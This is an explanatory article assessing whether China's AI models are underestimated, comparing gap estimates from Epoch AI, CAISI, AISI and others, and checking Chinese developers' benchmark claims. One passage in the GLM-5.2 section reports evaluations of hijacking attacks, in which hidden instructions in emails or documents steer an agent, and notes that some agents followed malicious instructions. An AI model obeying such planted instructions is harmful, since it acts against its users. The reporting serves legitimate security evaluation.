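# Is China underestimated in the race to build advanced AI? Judging the claim from recent models, chips, talent and alleged theft

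## What it would mean for China to be underestimated

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known outside the field, released R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The release started a continuing argument among politicians, investors and researchers over whether the West underestimates Chinese models. In an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, judged that R1 essentially replicated o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had first shown the previous September.

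The training cost drew as much attention as the quality. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on the risks of AI, recalls that people quoted a figure of about $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions on a model. The figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the official training run of V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1. It excludes the research and experiments before that run.

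The stock market reacted on Monday 27 January. Shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most AI models run on, fell 17%. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in value, then the biggest one-day loss of any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19% and that the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, fell more than 15%. The investor Marc Andreessen spoke of AI's Sputnik moment, and many people concluded that China had caught up.

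Specialists drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's release of R1. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might be speeding China up, because they pushed its engineers to get more out of less hardware. Amodei thought R1 made these export controls more important, and he called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated". He also thought the public had noticed DeepSeek a month late, because the real innovation was V3, released in December 2024, and the step from V3 to R1 was probably very cheap.

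It is hard to judge what investors thought of China from Nvidia's fall, because it reflected beliefs about both Chinese engineers and how many chips the world would need if training became cheap. Amodei found the fall "baffling" because, he argued, when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on bigger models and keep buying chips. By early November 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion. We can infer a good deal about demand for chips from that recovery, but very little about whether investors had misjudged DeepSeek.

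### The developers and their vocabulary

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can download, adapt and run these "open-weight" models. American regulators cannot directly control such releases, as Axios points out in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing, as better ones are released.

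Training has two broad stages: pre-training, in which a model learns from large bodies of text, and post-training, in which its makers teach it reasoning, coding and the use of tools. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 much more post-training. Post-training's share of compute has grown quickly. DeepSeek reports that V3 used about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training and only 5,000 for post-training. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and projects 55% for late 2026. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, cites these figures in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Comparisons of pre-training costs, like those that made headlines in January 2025, therefore leave out a growing share of the cost of training a frontier model.

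Compute, the processing power available to train and run models, depends mainly on the number and quality of AI chips. DeepSeek's chief executive named it as his company's real constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been.

Eight Chinese developers matter most to the argument. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, covers the recent models of the first four.

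- DeepSeek, the start-up behind V3 and R1, previewed its V4 model in April 2026.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up under Yang Zhilin, who came back to China from the United States, released Kimi K3 in July 2026.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the start-up behind the GLM models, with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026.
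- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users, by 80,000 Hours' count.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, has as its chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, another returnee from the United States.
- MiniMax, a start-up, trained the reasoning stage of its M1 model on 512 Nvidia chips for about $0.53 million, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).
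- Xiaomi, the maker of phones and electric cars, publishes the MiMo family of open-weight models.

### What makes the claim testable

To underestimate something is to judge it to be less than it proves to be. Anyone who claims that people underestimate China therefore has to specify who made the estimate, what they estimated and how it turned out. Most versions of the claim leave out at least one of these.

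Whether China is underestimated depends on who is making the estimate, because "the West" holds no single view. Officials, laboratories and forecasters give their own estimates, and others can be inferred from market prices. When the first American chip controls arrived in October 2022, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead, according to Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns. Those experts underestimated China, since R1 followed a little over two years later. That doesn't show that an official who put the gap at a few months in 2025 also underestimated it.

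China could be underestimated on its best model, its rate of progress, its compute, its talent, or its independence from American work. The choice of measure can change the answer even when two people assess the same company in the same week. Just after R1's release, David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", put the American lead at three to six months. He was comparing R1 with o1, which was about four months old, as Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reports. Amodei compared V3 with American models such as his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said it was close to the performance of models seven to ten months older. The two estimates are compatible because Sacks was measuring how long it took to copy a new kind of training, while Amodei was measuring how far the underlying model lagged in quality.

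Sacks ran into the same difficulty in June 2025, when he told a conference that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, citing a Reuters report, says the White House had to clarify that he meant models, and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind. His remarks also show the difference between how far behind China is and how fast it is catching up. In January 2025 he said that the Chinese companies were catching up "very, very fast", but by June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months, more than he had estimated a year earlier, though these are rough spoken figures.

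A single estimate can underestimate China in one sense and overestimate it in another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if their developers could no longer practise fast following, which means advancing more cheaply by building on what the leader has already shown to work. If an official said China was ten months behind, that would underestimate the best Chinese model by three or four months and overestimate, by about as much, what Chinese developers could do without American work to follow.

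The two readings are useful for different decisions. A government that wants to know when a dangerous capability will reach China needs the first number, while one that wants to know whether China would overtake a slower America needs something closer to the second. Researchers can test how a Chinese model performs today, but nobody can observe a China cut off from American research, so the second number has to be estimated using assumptions and is much less certain.

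The outcome has to be judged on a particular date and by a particular measure. Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models. A forecast graded in July would therefore have got a different grade in September, and a forecast without a date can't be graded. In the days after K3 appeared, Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", based on models that were only days old.

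### Who says what, and what they stand to gain

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast that China is "nanoseconds behind us" and called on America to compete, as Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win, then said in a statement later that day that it was nanoseconds behind, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Only a week earlier he had said that America was "well ahead". Between that remark and his comment to the Financial Times, he had failed to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell its powerful Blackwell chips in China, a market he values at $50 billion, as Combs (2025) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*.

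He talks differently about chips. The following month he said Nvidia is "generations ahead" of China, according to Fortune (2025). Both claims suit a chip seller, because together they mean that Chinese developers are good enough to be worth having as customers and that Chinese chips are not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's.

Sacks gave his figure of six to nine months while arguing against an approval agency for AI like the one for drugs. "So really, every month counts," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. After the release of Kimi K3, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with rules. Sacks is an AI investor and co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials signed off.

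In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and he presents this as compatible with keeping the American lead over China. He argues that democracies should hold a lead "as large as possible", a phrase quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To widen the lead, he would withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. These measures would also hold back Chinese competitors that threaten to take customers from his company, Anthropic.

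Qian thinks that Washington overestimates the threat. Qian argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people keep finding reasons to believe that China is about to win because they mistake stated ambitions for achievements and generalize from single examples. Qian has no chips or models to sell, but the essay does have a policy aim, which is to argue against using China as a standing reason not to regulate.

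Chinese official media have made a different complaint. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This charge is about American motives and includes no estimate of the gap. Chow made the boldest claim that the gap is closing, in a newspaper whose owner had just previewed one of the models in question.

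A narrow gap helps Huang argue for selling chips and Sacks argue against regulation. Amodei has incentives in both directions, since a close rival strengthens the case for export controls and a distant one leaves more room to slow down. In January 2025 he played down DeepSeek. Apart from him, the people who warn most loudly that China is close have something to gain from being believed. Their warnings are poor evidence that anyone underestimates China, and may well have led some listeners to overestimate it.

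### Which race

President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), but the phrase leaves open what there is to win. Huang usually means winning customers. He wants America to win "developers worldwide" and has called for policies that would give it 80% of the global AI market. Amodei means having the most capable systems, and a country could lead in one of these while trailing in the other.

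Qian's essay separates the inputs to AI progress (talent, electricity and data) from its results (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). People who say that China is winning often cite one of these inputs or results, but the claim at issue is about the step between them, building the most capable general models.

There is a case for giving more weight to how widely models are used, since a model earns no money and changes nothing until people use it. Chinese open-weight models have users around the world, including in the United States. In January 2025, Amodei argued for watching the frontier because AI systems may come to help build their successors, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A few months' lead could then matter more than a large share of the market. But if he is wrong, China could stay half a year behind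 for a decade without losing much. Either way, download counts and user numbers don't show how good the best Chinese model is. Talent, electricity and especially chips are relevant to that question, to the extent that they help Chinese developers build the next one.

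## Measuring how many months Chinese models trail

Every broad comparison from 2026 puts the best Chinese model behind the best American one, but they disagree about how far. Some measure the gap in months, others in points or per cent. For one model in one week of July, estimates ranged from just over one month to six, mostly because they used different tests and counted the gap differently.

### Two gaps and three ways to count them

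In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American frontier models first matched the capability of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American frontier. Researchers can measure the first from test scores and release dates, but the second is a forecast because it depends on how fast Chinese developers improve.

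The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose American models lead by 10 points on some scale and gain 20 points a year, while Chinese models gain 10. The American frontier was at the Chinese level six months ago, but Chinese developers will need a year to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimates a forward-looking gap of about 11 months, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months, to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 without a general release. The backward-looking figures in the same essay are about half as long. People who give a single number for the gap nearly always mean the backward-looking one.

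Measuring the gap in months requires a convention. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so capability rises in steps, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. We can count from the release of the American model that scores just above it, which gives the shortest gap, or the one just below, which gives the longest. We can also draw a trend line through the American models' scores and count from the date when the line passes the Chinese score.

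Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch's data of 1 September.

| Way of counting | American reference point | Date | Gap to K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next model above | GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6 | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
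| Next model below | GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Trend line | Line passes 157.3 | about 10 February 2026 | 5.1 months |

scaling01 had arrived at the same bracket in July from a preliminary K3 score almost two points lower, since K3 fell between the same two American models either way. Fitting a second line to the Chinese models and comparing the two lines gave 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers this last method because it also shows whether the gap is growing, but concedes that it could be unfair to K3, since it averages a possible breakthrough with the weaker models that came before.

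### From test scores to a single scale

All these sums need a scale on which to place the models. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the American standards agency NIST, built one for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it published on 1 May. The method, item response theory (IRT), comes from school exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who got what right. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions, and uses the simplest version of the formula:

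p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts θ − δ into p, so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their capabilities.

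CAISI reports capability in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where 400 points mean tenfold odds. (It rounds this to threefold odds for every 200 points.) V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, got 1260. The difference of 460 points works out at 10^(460/400), so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Each score has a margin of 28 points, which makes anything from about 11 to 18 times plausible. What fourteenfold odds mean in practice depends on how hard the task is:

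| V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The ratio describes single tasks and depends on the formula being right. The raw averages show a smaller gap. On PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, an odds ratio of only about 4.5. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio. The one-parameter formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, which is unlikely.

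CAISI converted points to months by fitting a line to each country's frontier models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It found that the American line leads by roughly eight months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a little over eight months earlier.

ECI uses the same logistic curve but fits it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark gets a difficulty D, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability C should score about σ(α(C − D)). A benchmark that barely separates good models from mediocre ones has a shallow slope, so it influences the result less. CAISI uses no slopes and weights five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

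ECI points and CAISI points are also different units, because Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ECI covers far more models and a longer history because a model can get a score without results from every test, but it relies on public benchmarks. CAISI ran its own tests, with the same limits on computing effort and the same supporting software for every model.

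### Why percentages mislead

Claims of parity often rest on percentages. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed". The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, according to the digest in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A 2.7% gap puts ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 at about 1,464, or 39 points lower. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

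Only differences in points are meaningful on such a scale, because its zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, Claude's lead would shrink to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would grow to 8.4%, but voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time. The American lead also grew between the two dates that Caixin Global gives. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about six points. The gap was several times larger in March 2026, although models from the two countries had swapped the top place more than once in between.

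A 56% preference means that people who ask the two models everyday questions will hardly notice which is better. It is much weaker evidence about difficult work, where one model may succeed and the other fail.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the Chinese lag at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily, a state-run newspaper. The article doesn't name the scale, which is needed to convert these percentages into months. On ECI, Kimi K3 was also about 3% behind the best public American model on the day it came out, a gap that took more than four months to cover at the recent pace of American progress. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro is 37% behind GPT-5.5, which CAISI estimates is a lag of eight months.

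The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100 and has a true zero, but its set of tests changes. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 early in 2026, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August the gap was again three points, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60 and Claude Opus 5 at 63, according to the company's announcement in Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. By late November the gap had grown to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

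The apparent collapse followed a change in Artificial Analysis' method. In the weeks before the November figures, it added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. An earlier revision had widened the gap between two models that hadn't changed. In August, Opus 5 had 63 points and the older GLM-5.2 had 53. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, which uses version 4.3 of the index, they have 51 and 39, so the lag grew from 16% to 24%. New American releases account for some of the November gap, but the published scores don't show how much.

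### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI has the longest series measuring the gap in months. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it took the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and counted back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

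The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the older closed models that performed most like them. The Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the models AISI tested through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

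In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. AISI therefore also warns against using its figure to predict how long Chinese developers would take to make a similar jump.

Epoch AI's newest comparison is also about cyber. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on a cyber-only version of ECI, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported this as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure is right, but it applies only to cyber, and AISI says that nobody should infer anything about other capabilities from its own cyber results.

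| Source | Date | What it compares | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | ECI, next model above | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | ECI, lenient rule for catching up | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese and American frontiers | Own tests, IRT, trend lines | about 8 months |
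| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 by trend lines |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 2.9 by trend lines |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | Own tests, matched models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | by November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber only | Cyber version of ECI | 6 to 7 months |
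| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | Percentage, scale not given | 15%, then 9% in May, about 3% in October |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points, after a change of method | 65 against 47 |

The estimates of the gap that account for test difficulty all fall between about four and eight months in 2026. Chinese experts sometimes give a lower figure. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months, which he called roughly one model generation.

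### Why some series converged

Old tests make models look more alike than they are. GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro is 51 percentage points on tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, but only nine points on tasks it solves 90% of the time. If both models improve at the same rate and the test stays the same, their scores will converge near the top while the difference in capability remains. Their scores would separate again on a harder test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to judge models of every period by one fixed set.

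The measured lag depends just as much on the mix of tests. When K3 came out, scaling01 used the same method on two indices and found a lag of under two months on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months on ECI. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and Chinese developers have concentrated on both. scaling01 considers that index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general capability. A company choosing a coding assistant may care more about everyday usefulness.

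Timing also plays a part. The backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Epoch AI's September scores allow the same count for some of the models that took the Chinese lead in 2026, each on the day of its release:

| Chinese leader | Released | ECI | American lead in points | Gap, by next model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 months |
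| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

The American lead in points grew slightly through the spring and then fell in July, so Chinese models did catch up by about a month in the middle of the year. By 1 September, K3 still had the highest Chinese score in the data, and the lag, counted the same way, had grown to 5.9 months, erasing that gain.

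### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points and four months. The four-month figure seems to contradict Epoch AI's own trend, in which the frontier gains 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

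Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can pass even when its best-estimate score is lower. When Epoch AI requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag rises from four months to six.

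The remaining month probably comes from the steps between releases. Epoch AI counts back to the last day before a better closed model appeared. This "next model above" convention gives the shortest gap.

Four months is therefore the smallest lag consistent with the data, and six is the better central estimate. Under the lenient rule, more test results would lengthen the reported lag by reducing the uncertainty, even if the models didn't change.

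These figures describe open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically. They are a fair substitute for figures on Chinese models in 2026, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, although Alibaba has withheld the weights of some, such as Qwen3-Max. They are a worse substitute for earlier years. Epoch AI puts the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at only three months for open models, compared with seven for Chinese models. For part of that time, the best open-weight models were American. When Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, no Chinese model scored as high.

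### An American examiner with private tests

CAISI's estimate of eight months is the longest of the recent general estimates, and CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competing countries. It is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on China. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement by rerunning all the tests, because PortBench isn't public and CAISI hasn't yet published a full description of it.

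This matters because of how CAISI weights the benchmarks. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on the science and mathematics tests and on the public software engineering test. It fell far behind on three others: a set of hacking challenges, PortBench, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning. Because CAISI weights the five domains equally, those three tests, two of which it developed itself, carry half the weight among the nine benchmarks it lists for V4 Pro.

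CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to show that it was running the model properly. Committing in advance does prevent choosing tests by their results, but CAISI could still have designed the suite around the strengths of American models, perhaps unintentionally.

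There are still good reasons to use private tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on them than closed models do, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public tests. If so, an index that uses only public tests will overstate the abilities of Chinese models. The American government also did not write all the private questions, since those in ARC-AGI-2 belong to an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation.

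The best check on CAISI's estimate is V4 Pro's score on another organization's scale. Epoch AI gives it 149.2, just below GPT-5 and above OpenAI's o3-pro. The release dates of those two models imply a lag of 8.5 to 10.5 months, at least as long as the one CAISI found. CAISI's result for this model can therefore be explained without bias in the private tests.

CAISI's choice of model is a more serious problem. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but on ECI, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored nearly two points higher and was only 5.1 to 6.4 months behind. The eight-month estimate holds up well for DeepSeek's flagship but was probably about two months too long for China's best model in the spring of 2026.

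### Models held back before release

All these counts use public release dates, but developers have their models earlier. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its figures may understate the true gap. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. scaling01 converts Anthropic's published scores for the model into an ECI of about 161, close to the 160 that Claude Fable 5 had at the time. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the public got this level of capability three and a half months after Anthropic may first have had it, though scaling01 isn't certain that the February version was the same model.

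Adding Mythos Preview to the American record doesn't change the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, because K3 only matches models that OpenAI had released by early March. It will affect that gap when a Chinese model reaches the level of Fable 5. The forward-looking gap widens immediately, because Chinese developers have to reach a frontier higher than the public one.

scaling01 would add perhaps another month because American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly before release. Chinese developers also finish models before they publish them, however, and only the difference between the two delays changes the gap. Little is known about the Chinese delays, so the size of this correction is a guess, although it probably lengthens the American lead.

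## Testing recent Chinese models against their makers' claims

A developer that releases a model usually publishes test scores with it, and chooses which ones. Outsiders can check its claim in four steps:

1. Write down exactly what the developer claims, including the rival models and the tests.
2. Separate the public tests, which anyone can download and train on, from the held-out tests, whose owners keep the questions or answers back.
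3. Look for domains in which the developer published nothing.
4. Compare the claim with independent runs, both of the same tests and of different ones.

Rerunning a test shows whether the developer reported its score honestly. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published score for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, as it had earlier done with DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro. Testers' results differ from developers' claims when the testers use other questions.

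### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and reported results about level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026), V4 Pro scored 93.5% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, against 88.8% for Opus 4.6, and narrowly beat GPT-5.4's rating on the programming contest site Codeforces. DeepSeek also published results in which V4 Pro lost, such as its 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 40.0% for Opus 4.6.

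CAISI's lower estimate, about the level of GPT-5, rests on nine tests of V4 Pro, of which these are six:

| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
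| PortBench (software) | Held out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's school mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a public science test, so DeepSeek's claim is accurate for questions of that kind. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on three tests that were not in DeepSeek's report: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the result is tested with hidden checks. V4 Pro's hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from part of the test.

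A model's score on a single test also depends on who runs it. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in published software, but CAISI measured 74%. CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 was also lower, at 81% compared with the 88.7% reported by International Business Times, so the gap alone doesn't suggest that DeepSeek exaggerated. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, supporting software and limits on computing effort. V4 Pro is seven or eight points behind GPT-5.5 in both sets of figures.

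International Business Times reports that analysts criticised DeepSeek for comparing V4 Pro with older rivals in several cases. DeepSeek could object that CAISI tested a preview of V4 Pro, which became generally available only on 13 August.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. The company said the model's capability was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" at similar token consumption. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.

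In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but not that it was close to Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a held-out test, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 75% compared with 87%. Z.ai's claim therefore fails on both tests, where GLM-5.2 also scored below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai could answer that it compared models using similar numbers of tokens, whereas CAISI's scores were not matched in this way.

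Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. On science and mathematics questions, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.8. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt, which tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower, a drop larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on any of the three tests.

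Z.ai published no results for hacking, for safeguards against misuse, or for resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026 at hacking, which means it trailed American models by less in hacking than it did overall. The newest American models were still well ahead. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

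GLM-5.2 also withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. In September 2025, CAISI had found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 still resisted attacks less well than the American models when CAISI developed new ones against it, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than they did.

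### Kimi K3

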